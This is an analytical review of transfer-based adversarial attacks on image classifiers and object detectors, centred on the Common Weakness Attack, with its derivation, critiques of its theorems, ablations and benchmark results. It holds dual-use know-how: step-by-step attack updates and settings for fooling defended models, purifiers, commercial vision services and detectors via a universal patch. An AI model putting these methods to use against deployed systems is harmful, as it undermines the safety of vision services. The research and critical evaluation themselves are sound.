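# The Common Weakness Attack: flat, shared optima and the transfer of adversarial examples

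## Transfer attacks before 2023: from one surrogate model to an averaged ensemble

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph, the model is a neural network that assigns it one of a thousand labels, and the change is hard for a person to see. Many adversarial examples also fool models that were not used to make them, which researchers call transfer. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), a method for making images that transfer well. It builds on about ten years of earlier work.

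Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that these examples transfer between networks. In one experiment, on small images of handwritten digits, they computed adversarial examples on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. A second network, with layers of 100 units, misclassified 20.3% of them, but random noise of greater average size caused it no errors. Transfer also occurred between networks that had no training images in common, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training run.

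### Terms, and the size of the change

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, an open model whose weights they have, and uses it against a victim model. An attack is white-box if the attacker can inspect the victim's weights and gradients, and black-box if not. Some black-box attackers send the victim many queries and learn from its answers. Transfer attackers need no queries, so they are harder to notice. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

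Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a large benchmark of transfer attacks, define the attack success rate as the share of adversarial examples that the victim model misclassifies. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a "fooling rate", which measures this share only among examples that fooled the surrogate. The two rates barely differ when an attack fools its surrogate nearly every time, as most iterative attacks do.

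Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any one value may change, as a fraction of that range. At 16/255, the usual setting in this literature, a value of 128 may become anything from 112 to 144, a change of up to about 6.3% of the range in either direction. At 4/255, the limits are 124 and 132, or about 1.6%.

Changes this small are enough because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a linear model that has n inputs and weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by εmn. The total effect grows with n even though the limit on each input stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs.

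### Training an image on models

Chen and colleagues write the transfer attack as a constrained minimization:

$$\min_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\,L(f(x),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x-x_{nat}\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x_{nat}$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of all classifiers for the task. The loss $L$ is the logarithm of the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct label, so a low loss means a successful attack. The constraint is the perturbation budget. Many papers maximize $J=-L$ instead, which only flips the sign of each step. Attackers cannot average over every possible classifier, so they replace $\mathcal{F}$ with a few surrogates.

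*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) explicitly compares crafting a transferable adversarial example to training a model. The image's pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogate models to the training data, and the victim model to the test data. Transfer corresponds to generalization, so an example that fools only its surrogates has overfitted. Most later methods come from this analogy, since anything that helps a network generalize might also help an image transfer.

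The analogy is loose because guarantees about generalization normally assume many training items, drawn from the same source as the test items. An attacker has perhaps three to six surrogates, chosen largely because they are available, and the victim may be a very different kind of model. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that one standard combination of attacks, computed on the convolutional network ResNet-50, fooled another convolutional network 89.0% of the time but a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, only 27.9% of the time.

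### From one step to momentum

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its sign, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that lowers $L$:

$$x = x_{nat}-\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_{nat}),y))$$

The iterated form takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. MI, the momentum iterative method that Dong and colleagues proposed, adds a running total of past gradients:

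$$m \leftarrow \mu\, m+\frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}(x_t-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(m))$$

The division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale, and the clipping keeps the image within the budget. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. Dong and colleagues found that a value near 1 worked best, which amounts to adding up all the gradients so far.

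They tested the three methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16/255, with ten steps for the iterated methods. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rates (%) were as follows.

| Method | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
| Iterated | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
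| MI | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

The iterated method beats the single step on the surrogate but does worse on every other model, so in terms of the analogy it overfits. Dong and colleagues explain that each model has odd regions around an image where it happens to fail, and a greedy search ends up in them. Momentum steadies the direction of the search and carries the image past these regions. Wang and colleagues found the same ordering when they reran the methods with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Average success rates on their twelve other victim models work out to 28.7% for the single step, 21.7% for the iterated method and 33.1% for MI.

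### Two kinds of defence

The last column of the table shows what a defence can do against attacks built on a single surrogate. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. With an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The stronger version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also made attacks transfer less often between two models trained this way than between two ordinary models.

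Input purification cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. The purifier NRP is a network trained to remove perturbations. DiffPure adds noise to the image to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of model used in many image generators. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MI examples from ResNet-50 succeeded only 13.3% of the time against DiffPure.

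Success rates in that benchmark count every wrong label, including those on images the model would have misclassified anyway, so they can overstate an attack's effect on defended models. The adversarially trained victim misclassified 40.0% of the single-step examples, 39.7% of the iterated ones and 40.6% of the MI ones, but most of these mistakes are probably ordinary error.

### Averaging several surrogates

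More training data helps a network generalize, and by analogy, using more surrogates should help an adversarial image transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) were the first to try such ensemble attacks, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Targeted examples made with one surrogate almost never caused another model to predict the target label, but a large proportion of those made with several surrogates did. The ensemble images also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier that the team could not inspect.

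Liu and colleagues averaged the models' predicted probabilities. Dong and colleagues added two alternatives, which became the standard ones. The attacker can average the losses of the n surrogates, or average their logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, and compute one loss from the result:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(f_i(x),y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad L\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i(x),\,y\Big)$$

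What the attacker averages affects the success rate. With Inception v3 as the victim and three other networks as surrogates, MI reached 87.9% with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. The best single surrogate of the three reached 69.8%. The derivative may partly explain the advantage of logits. When the attacker averages losses, a surrogate that still gives the correct label a probability near 1 has a gradient near zero, so the surrogate furthest from being fooled has the least influence on the next step. Averaging logits avoids this because all the surrogates share one set of probabilities.

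Ensemble attacks also had some success against adversarially trained models. Dong and colleagues held out each of three such models in turn and attacked the other six networks in their collection together. They fooled the held-out model between 23.3% and 40.3% of the time, and they won both attack contests at NIPS 2017 with the method.

However, the average loss can be low at a point that works extremely well against two surrogates and hardly at all against a third, and a new victim may resemble the third. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared the directions in which different surrogates' gradients would push the same image. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was very low.

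Their remedy, SVRE, borrows a technique for reducing the variance of gradients in network training. At each step the attacker first computes the average gradient $g_{ens}$ at the current image $x_t$. An inner loop follows, of 16 rounds if there are four surrogates. In each round the attacker picks one surrogate k at random, takes its gradient at a trial image $\tilde{x}$, and subtracts the amount by which that surrogate differed from the average when the loop began:

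$$\tilde{g}=\nabla L_k(\tilde{x})-\big(\nabla L_k(x_t)-g_{ens}\big)$$

The trial image moves along these corrected gradients, and the real image then takes one step in their accumulated direction. With MI as the base attack and three surrogates, SVRE raised average success on a held-out fourth network from 84.1% to 93.6%. With four surrogates, it raised average success on three adversarially trained victims from 44.0% to 54.2%. Each step takes nine times as much computation as plain averaging, but Xiong and colleagues showed that running plain averaging for more steps made its transfer worse, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

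SVRE's advantage over plain averaging has not carried over to a broader test. Wang and colleagues used four convolutional surrogates and found that SVRE's average success rate on the nine victims outside the ensemble was 51.4%, against 52.2% for plain averaging. Those victims include four transformers, whereas three of the four networks in the original held-out test belonged to the Inception family. That may explain why the results differ, though the benchmark was not designed to test this.

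### Flat and sharp solutions

Even when the surrogates agree, an image with a low loss on them can also fail against the victim. For an image with a single pixel, the surrogate's loss is a curve over the pixel's value. Suppose this curve has two equally deep valleys, one narrow and one wide, and the victim's curve has roughly the same shape but sits a little to one side. A point at the bottom of the surrogate's narrow valley lands high on the wall of the victim's, and the attack fails. A point at the bottom of the wide valley is still near the bottom of the victim's. If the curve near its lowest point is a parabola with curvature h, a sideways shift of d raises the loss by ½hd², so the same shift raises the loss a hundred times as much in a valley with a hundred times the curvature. Flatness means that the loss changes little when the input moves a little, and its opposite is sharpness.

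The idea came from research on training networks, as *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) recounts. There the horizontal axis stands for the network's weights, and many studies had linked flatter minima to better performance on new data. Qin and colleagues carried it over to images with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP), which seeks a point whose worst neighbour still has a low loss:

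$$\min_{x}\ \max_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon_n}L(f(x+n),y)$$

At each iteration, the attacker first looks for a nearby image that makes the attack less successful, typically by taking eight small steps that raise the attack's loss as far as possible within a distance $\varepsilon_n$ of the current image. The attacker then computes the gradient at that nearby image and uses it to update the current one. In most of the experiments, $\varepsilon_n$ was 16/255, as large as the perturbation budget, so the flat region that RAP looks for is not tiny.

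Adding RAP to MI raised average success by 16.3 percentage points. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, for instance, success rose from 50.3% to 75.9%. In a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, again from one surrogate, RAP with a late start succeeded on 342 of 500 images, compared with 232 for the same attack without RAP. But with VGG-16 as the surrogate and no momentum, RAP lowered success on ResNet-50 from 53.7% to 53.0%.

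It is harder to say how much of this is due to flatness. Qin and colleagues plotted the loss around their examples and found it flatter than around the baselines' examples, which fits the explanation. But RAP also computes about nine gradients for every one in the baseline. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reports 207 seconds per batch of images for RAP, against 30 for a rival that seeks flatness by penalizing large gradients. This much faster method also improves transfer, which is better evidence that flatness helps than RAP's results alone.

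*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) later proved an upper bound on the gap between an attack's risk on the target and its measured risk on the surrogates. The bound has one penalty for sharpness and another for the discrepancy between models. RAP addresses only the sharpness. When Qin and colleagues attacked four surrogates at once, to test their attack on defended models, they simply averaged the logits.

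## 2023: the common weakness idea and the algorithm built on it

Chen and colleagues derived both concerns, sharpness and disagreement between models, from one expression and built an attack with one part to address each. They published it in 2024 at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

### What makes a weakness common

Take a candidate image $x$ and a model $f_i$. Let $p_i$ be the model's nearest optimum, a nearby image at which the loss $L$ reaches a local minimum. Around $p_i$ the loss is roughly a constant plus a quadratic bowl, so the average over all models is roughly

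$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_i(p_i),y)+\tfrac12 (x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\Big]$$

$H_i$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how strongly the bowl curves in each direction. There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at the bottom of the bowl.

The constant is the loss the attacker could reach by attacking that model alone. Chen and colleagues set it aside, citing results that local optima of neural networks are nearly as good as the global one. Those results concern a network's weights during training, and may not hold for an image's pixels. The quadratic term is the extra loss from having to use one image against every model. Theorem 3.1 bounds it (without the factor ½):

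$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\big]\le \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H_i\rVert_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-p_i\rVert_2^2\big]$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert H_i\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, measures sharpness. The other factor is the average squared distance from the image to the models' optima. A common weakness is a point where both factors are small. The definition sets no cut-off for "small", so whether a point is a common weakness is a matter of degree.

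Suppose an image has one pixel and there are two models. At candidate A, both loss curves have curvature 4 and the two optima lie 0.5 away on either side, so each model's loss is ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 above its minimum. At candidate B, the curvature is 1 and the optima lie 0.1 away on either side, so the extra loss is 0.005, a hundredth as much. Flattening A's curves to curvature 1 would alone cut its extra loss to 0.125, and moving its optima to 0.1 away instead would cut it to 0.02.

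Minimizing the surrogates' average loss already minimizes this extra loss on the surrogates, since it is part of the average. Targeting flatness and closeness separately helps only if they carry over to unseen models better than a low loss does. Chen and colleagues could cite earlier research on training networks for flatness, but Chen (2024), in *Loss Landscape and Generalization*, a talk that covers the attack, presents the link between closeness and transfer as a new conjecture.

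An appendix to an early version of the paper supports the conjecture with a simple statistical model. It treats the optima of all classifiers as draws from a normal distribution around some centre, and the surrogates as a random sample of classifiers. Under this model, if the surrogates' optima cluster tightly, the victims' optima probably do too. If an attacker has six surrogates and the average squared distance of their optima is half as large at one point as at another, the appendix's formula gives a probability of about 77% that the whole population clusters more tightly at the first point. But attackers do not sample surrogates at random. The six surrogates in the paper's main experiments are four ordinarily trained ResNets, one adversarially trained ResNet and one adversarially trained transformer.

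### SAM: one step up, then down

Minimizing the Hessian norm directly would require third derivatives, which are too expensive. Chen and colleagues instead adapted sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method for training networks. The attacker averages the logits of the n surrogates, takes one step of size r that makes the attack worse, and then descends from there:

$$x_t^{r}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x_t+r\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i f_i(x_t),y\big)\Big)$$

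$$x_t^{f}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x_t^{r}-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i f_i(x_t^{r}),y\big)\Big)$$

The update is the whole displacement, $x_t^f-x_t$. Its structure resembles RAP's, but the steps are much smaller. SAM takes a single uphill step of about one colour level (1/255) and then descends by about three levels.

A short calculation shows why an uphill gradient helps. To first order, the gradient at $x+r\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$ equals the gradient of

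$$L(x)+r\,\lVert\nabla L(x)\rVert_1$$

at the original point. Descending along it therefore lowers both the loss and the steepness of the loss around the image. Steepness is not the same as the Hessian norm in Theorem 3.1, but the two are related, because at a given distance from the bottom of a bowl, the slope is proportional to the curvature.

### CSE: visiting the surrogates in turn

The attacker does not know where the surrogates' optima are, so the distance term needs a substitute as well. Theorem 3.2 offers one in terms of the surrogates' gradients $g_i$ at the image:

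$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x-p_i\rVert_2^2\;\le\;-\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j$$

Here M is the largest value of $\lVert H_i^{-1}\rVert_F^2$ among the surrogates. The bound implies that the image must be closer to the optima when the dot products between the gradients are larger.

The cosine similarity encourager (CSE) is meant to make the gradients agree. The attacker steps against the first surrogate's gradient, computes the second surrogate's gradient at the resulting image, steps against that, and so on through the ensemble:

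$$x_t^{i}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x_t^{i-1}-\beta\,\frac{\nabla_x L(f_i(x_t^{i-1}),y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(f_i(x_t^{i-1}),y)\rVert_2}\Big)$$

After the last surrogate, the attacker returns to $x_t$ and uses the total displacement, $x_t^n-x_t$, as the direction for the real step. Chen and colleagues took the scheme from a 2018 algorithm for meta-learning, the training of models that learn new tasks quickly, and added division by the gradient's length.

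Visiting the surrogates in turn differs from adding up their gradients because each step changes the next gradient. Take two surrogates with unit gradients $u_1$ and $u_2$. If β is small, and one averages over the two possible orders, the displacement is approximately

$$-\beta\,(u_1+u_2)+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla_x\cos(g_1,g_2)+O(\beta^3)$$

The β term is ordinary descent on both losses. The β² term moves the image towards points where the directions of the two gradients are more similar. The attacker never computes a second derivative, because comparing gradients at slightly different images gives the same information.

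Normalization matters when one surrogate has much larger gradients than another. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradients are (8, 6) on surrogate A and (−0.8, 0.6) on surrogate B. They conflict on the first pixel and agree on the second, but A's gradient is ten times as long. Their plain sum is (7.2, 6.6), and a small step against it lowers A's loss but raises B's. After normalization, A's gradient becomes (0.8, 0.6), B's stays the same, and the sum is (0, 1.2). A small step against this sum changes only the second pixel and lowers both losses.

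### The combined attack and its cost

CWA keeps SAM's uphill step and replaces its downhill step with CSE's round of visits. Combined with momentum it becomes MI-CWA, which repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the averaged logits and step uphill: $x_t^0=\mathrm{clip}(x_t+r\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g))$.
2. For each surrogate i in turn, add its normalized gradient to an inner momentum, $\hat m\leftarrow\mu\hat m+g_i/\lVert g_i\rVert_2$, and move to $x_t^i=\mathrm{clip}(x_t^{i-1}-\beta\hat m)$.
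3. Add the displacement to an outer momentum, $m\leftarrow\mu m+(x_t^n-x_t)$, and take the real step, $x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(m))$.

Chen and colleagues ran ten such steps with μ = 1, r = 16/255/15, α = 16/255/5 and β = 50. Each step needs n gradients for the uphill move and n for the visits, so the full attack needs 20n gradients, compared with 10n for MI. They also timed the attacks with their six surrogates.

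| Method | Gradient evaluations | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 10n | 0.8 |
| MI-CSE | 10n | 1.0 |
| MI-SAM | 20n | 1.7 |
| MI-CWA | 20n | 1.8 |
| SVRE | 30n | 3.0 |
| RAP | 3,400n | 168.2 |

In the 2024 talk, Chen said the method has "exactly same time complexity" as MI. Measured by the number of gradients computed, that is true of MI-CSE, but MI-CWA needs twice as many per step. The extra computation does not seem to explain MI-CWA's advantage. With five steps, it uses as many gradients as MI does with ten, and it still transferred better on average than the methods it was compared with.

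The three updates in CWA can use any optimizer, so an attacker can build CWA into other attacks. One such attack, the spectrum simulation attack (SSA), varies an image's frequency content while computing gradients. The combined SSA-CWA needs 210n gradients and took 26.3 seconds, compared with 200n gradients and 18.5 seconds for SSA alone.

### Gaps in the derivation

Theorem 3.1 assumes that sharpness and squared distance are uncorrelated across models. Chen and colleagues argue that the two can be treated as independent because sharpness describes the shape of the loss surface and distance describes its position. The bound can fail only if the correlation is positive, meaning that sharper models tend to be more distant. For example, if two models have curvatures 7 and 1 and squared distances 0.4 and 0.1, the average of the products is 1.45, but the product of the averages is 1.0. If the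 distances are swapped so that the sharper model is nearer, the average of the products falls to 0.55 and the bound holds.

The bound can also be very loose. If a bowl curves equally in all 150,528 directions, the Frobenius norm is about 388 (√150,528) times the curvature in any one direction, and the bound overstates the extra loss by the same factor. A smaller bound therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

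Theorem 3.2 has a more serious problem. On the quadratic approximation, $x-p_i=H_i^{-1}g_i$, so the squared distances add up to at most $M\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert^2$. Chen and colleagues then use the identity

$$\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert^2=\Big\lVert\sum_i g_i\Big\rVert^2-2\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i}g_i\cdot g_j$$

and set the first term on the right to zero, because the summed gradient vanishes at the ensemble's optimum. Anywhere else that term has to stay. It grows as the gradients come to agree, and exactly offsets the gain from larger dot products. What remains depends only on how long the gradients are.

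There is little reason to expect the attack to end at such an optimum. The best image often lies on the edge of the perturbation budget, where the gradient need not be zero. MI-CWA also takes sign steps of a fixed size, and *The Power of Decaying Steps* identifies step sizes that never shrink as one reason such attacks fail to converge.

Even at the ensemble's optimum, Theorem 3.2 concerns the dot products of the surrogates' gradients, whereas CSE is designed to raise their cosines. Chen and colleagues switched to cosines because maximizing dot products makes the gradients explode and does not combine well with SAM. But cosines ignore the gradients' lengths. With two surrogates, the gradients at the ensemble's optimum are equal and opposite, so their cosine is −1 however far apart the surrogates' own optima are. A step in a direction that suits every surrogate lowers all their losses at once,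 as the two-pixel example shows, and this is a better reason to want the gradients to agree. It concerns the path the image takes and doesn't depend on Theorem 3.2.

CSE's derivation also requires β to be close to zero, and 50 is far from it. The paper gives its other step sizes as fractions of 255, which implies pixel values from 0 to 1. *Torchattacks*, a library of such attacks (Kim, 2020), also requires that scale. At a budget of 16/255, the longest distance between any two points in the allowed box is 2 × 16/255 × √150,528, or about 49, so a step of length 50 would leave the box from any starting point. A pixel with a gradient of typical size would move 33 levels when its limit is 16, and clipping would stop it at the edge. The inner momentum, which the derivation leaves out, can make the steps even longer.

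A tiny β would not work in the combined attack. SAM's uphill step is about 1.6 long on this scale, so with β near zero, the total displacement would point uphill. In tests, success rose with β and then levelled off or fell. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing weight of the cosine term and the later fall to approximation error. But at β = 50 the expansion is no longer accurate, so it can't be used to show that the β² term makes the attack work.

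Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised part of this problem in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a follow-up that Huanran Chen co-wrote. They object that CSE fixes the ratio of ordinary descent to cosine regularization at 1 : β/2, and that its error is of order β³ although β is usually greater than one. Their method, ST, subtracts the averaged normalized gradient from the displacement and gives the remainder its own weight. They describe the resulting error as only of order β. But ST achieves this by dividing the remainder by β²/2, which shrinks the cosine term as well, so the error is no smaller relative to the term it affects. They also set β to 250. Choosing the weights freely gained at most 2.3 percentage points over MI-CWA on eight adversarially trained victims, and in a 2024 talk Chen still called 1 : β/2 the best trade-off.

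### Evidence for the mechanism

A method can work for reasons other than those in its derivation, so measurements of flatness and agreement matter more than the proofs. Chen and colleagues compared images made with MI and with MI-CWA on adversarially trained victims. For each victim, they ran a white-box attack from the finished image to find that victim's nearby optimum, then plotted the loss along the line between the two points. The curves were much flatter around the MI-CWA image, and the optima were closer to it.

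This is what the theory predicts, but each curve shows only one direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions. An image that already fools a victim model is also probably closer to that model's optimum, so closeness is partly another measure of the attack's success. The plots compare MI with the complete MI-CWA, so they can't separate the effect of SAM from that of CSE.

The average cosine similarities between gradients rose in every comparison, but not by much.

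| Pairs of models | MI | MI-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and surrogate | 0.185 | 0.193 |
| Surrogate and victim | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Victim and victim | 0.061 | 0.076 |

The surrogate figures may understate the change. If the average includes each model paired with itself, six of the 36 pairs have a cosine of 1 and add 0.167 to the average under any attack. The other 30 pairs would then average about 0.022 for MI and 0.032 for MI-CWA, almost the same as the figures for surrogate-victim pairs.

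A cosine of 0.024 is small but well above chance, since two random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude. For a short step of fixed length along a surrogate's gradient, the drop in the victim's loss is proportional to the cosine. An increase from 0.024 to 0.032 therefore makes each step about a third more effective, if the victim's gradient stays equally long. That could well matter over ten steps, but it is harder to see how it could explain gains of tens of percentage points on some adversarially trained victims, unless the increase is much larger for particular pairs than on average. The higher cosines could also be a result of where the attack ends up rather than the cause.

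Normalization may explain part of the gain more simply. If the two adversarially trained surrogates have smaller gradients than the four ordinary ones, plain averaging would give them almost no influence, and normalization would restore it. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that normalization doesn't explain the whole gain. ST separates the averaged normalized gradient from the rest of the displacement, and transfer gradually declined as they reduced the weight of the rest. Visiting the surrogates in turn therefore also seems to help, though with steps of that size the cosine term may not be the reason.

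The evidence for SAM's contribution is mixed. When Chen and colleagues removed momentum from their attacks, adding SAM to CSE raised success on all eight adversarially trained victim models but lowered it on all 16 ordinary ones. Theorem 3.1 does not predict this split, since flatness and closeness are supposed to help against any victim.

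## 2023 to 2026: results on classifiers and detectors, and how they held up

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs at a budget of 16/255. The 31 victims were 16 ordinary classifiers, eight adversarially trained ones, and seven classifiers behind some other defence, such as purification or JPEG compression. Two of the six surrogates, a ResNet-50 and the transformer XCiT-S12, were also adversarially trained.

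Against the strongest defended models, MI-CWA beat MI by about 30 percentage points. The gains were largest on two larger versions of XCiT-S12. MI fooled one of them, XCiT-L12, 19.8% of the time, while CWA reached 72.0% even without momentum. MI already fooled ordinary models 82.1% of the time on average, which left less room for improvement. SSA-CWA fooled most of these models more than 99% of the time.

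SSA-CWA also succeeded 97.5% of the time against DiffPure, the purifier that uses a diffusion model. Most of that success probably comes from SSA, the method that varies an image's frequency content. In an appendix test with only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates, SSA alone reached 96.0% against DiffPure, SSA-CWA 95.0% and MI-CWA 79.5%. The classifier behind DiffPure was also a ResNet-50, the same architecture as two of the six surrogates. This shared architecture can't fully explain the result, because SSA-CWA still reached 94.6% with three Inception-type networks and a ResNet-152 as surrogates. SSA alone reached 89.9% in that test, so CWA did help there.

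Success rates against these defences depend heavily on the budget. Researchers mostly evaluate the defences at 4/255, a quarter of the budget in the main experiment. At 4/255, SSA-CWA succeeded against DiffPure 33.2% of the time, compared with 23.9% for a single gradient-sign step and 40.4% for TI, a 2019 method that in effect averages gradients over shifted copies of the image. Chen and colleagues report that, at this budget, their attacks beat earlier methods by about 5 points on adversarially trained models. MI-CWA fooled XCiT-L12 22.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the single step.

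They also report an average lead of about 20 points over a 2021 method when all the surrogates come from one family of networks. That method was designed for targeted attacks, which are harder. The paper does not say whether MI-CWA also had to produce a chosen label, so the comparison may not be like for like.

### A patch that hides objects from detectors

Chen and colleagues attacked object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. They optimized a universal patch, a single pattern to paste into any image, on two surrogates, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. They measured the detectors' accuracy by mean average precision, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Across eight detectors, the CWA patch lowered the score to 9.85, compared with 31.48 for a patch made by averaging the two surrogates' losses.

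Those averages include the surrogates. On the other six detectors, the averages work out to 12.4 and 37.4, so CWA's lead is larger without them. But four of the six, like the surrogates, belong to the YOLO family, and the lead was smallest on SSD, one of the two that do not (25.56 against 35.04).

The CWA patch also beat single-model patches on the models they were trained on. It lowered YOLOv3's score to 2.32, while a patch trained on YOLOv3 alone lowered it only to 12.35. Chen and colleagues attribute this to transfer between images, since they trained the patches on one set of photographs and tested them on another. The result could also mean that CWA is a better optimizer for this problem, in which case the gains on unseen detectors are not all due to a common weakness.

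### What the gains depend on

Chen and colleagues repeated the classifier experiment without the two robust surrogates, leaving four ordinary ResNets. The success rates (%) below are from that test, at 16/255, and the averages are calculated from the individual results.

| Victim | MI | MI-SAM | MI-CSE | MI-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 90.8 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| MobileNet-V3 (convolutional) | 69.5 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 79.9 |
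| Swin-S (transformer) | 60.3 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 52.9 | 61.9 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| XCiT-L12 (adversarially trained) | 16.3 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| All eight adversarially trained, average | 34.8 | 36.6 | 36.8 | 36.7 |

The large gain on adversarially trained models has disappeared. MI-CWA's average lead over MI is 1.9 points, and on XCiT-L12 it does no better than the single gradient-sign step, which scored 18.7%. Much of what remains is probably ordinary error. The average lead was nearly the same in the test with Inception-type surrogates, at 2.3 points.

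Results on ViT-B/16 depend on the surrogates in the same way. MI-CSE beat MI by nearly 30 points with all six surrogates but fell 4.1 points behind with only the four ResNets. Chen and colleagues attribute the first result to the presence of a similar surrogate. When the attacker averages the models, the four ResNets outweigh the one transformer, whereas CSE takes a separate step on it. If no surrogate resembles the victim, CSE loses this advantage, and focusing on what the ResNets have in common seems to make the image less effective against a transformer.

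With only ResNets as surrogates, SAM raised the success rate by 9.0 points on ViT-B/16 and 10.5 on Swin-S, but it added little on robust models. In the six-surrogate experiment without momentum, the plain iterated attack fooled XCiT-L12 15.7% of the time, SAM alone 20.5% and CSE alone 67.1%. Over all eight adversarially trained victims, the averages were 29.8%, 36.5% and 73.6%, respectively.

So flatness helps on unfamiliar architectures, and the large gains on robust models come from CSE and need a related surrogate. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) independently found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same training strategy, which fits this reading. The appendix tests don't show which kind of relationship between surrogate and target matters most, because dropping the two robust surrogates removed the only transformer and all the adversarial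 training at once, and also shrank the ensemble from six models to four.

Chen and colleagues concluded from the test with only ResNet surrogates that SSA-CWA still generalizes well when the surrogates are less diverse. Their results support this for ordinary convolutional networks, where adding CWA to SSA raised the success rate on all 13 victims. But it lowered the rate on all three ordinary victims that use attention (from 81.4% to 71.7% on ViT-B/16, for instance) and on seven of the eight adversarially trained victims.

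### Independent tests

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests CWA in roughly this unfavourable setting. The surrogates were the same four ordinary convolutional networks they used to test SVRE. CWA averaged 59.7% over all 13 models, including the four surrogates, against 66.8% for plain averaging with MI. On the nine models outside the ensemble, CWA averaged 43.2%, nine points below plain averaging.

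| Victim | Plain averaging | CWA |
|---|---|---|
| Four transformers, average | 54.4 | 39.7 |
| Adversarially trained model | 43.4 | 43.9 |
| HGD (a denoising defence) | 63.0 | 42.7 |
| NRP | 93.8 | 96.0 |
| DiffPure | 20.6 | 16.9 |
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 99.4 | 87.1 |

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that methods such as CWA outperform plain averaging. But of the four methods they cite for this claim, only AdaEA, which adapts the surrogates' weights, did so in their own results, with 67.1%.

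From the ResNet-only test, we would expect CWA's losses on transformers and its lack of any real gain on the adversarially trained model. Every ordinary convolutional victim in the benchmark was also a surrogate, so the benchmark could not measure the gains that Chen and colleagues found on unseen ordinary convolutional networks.

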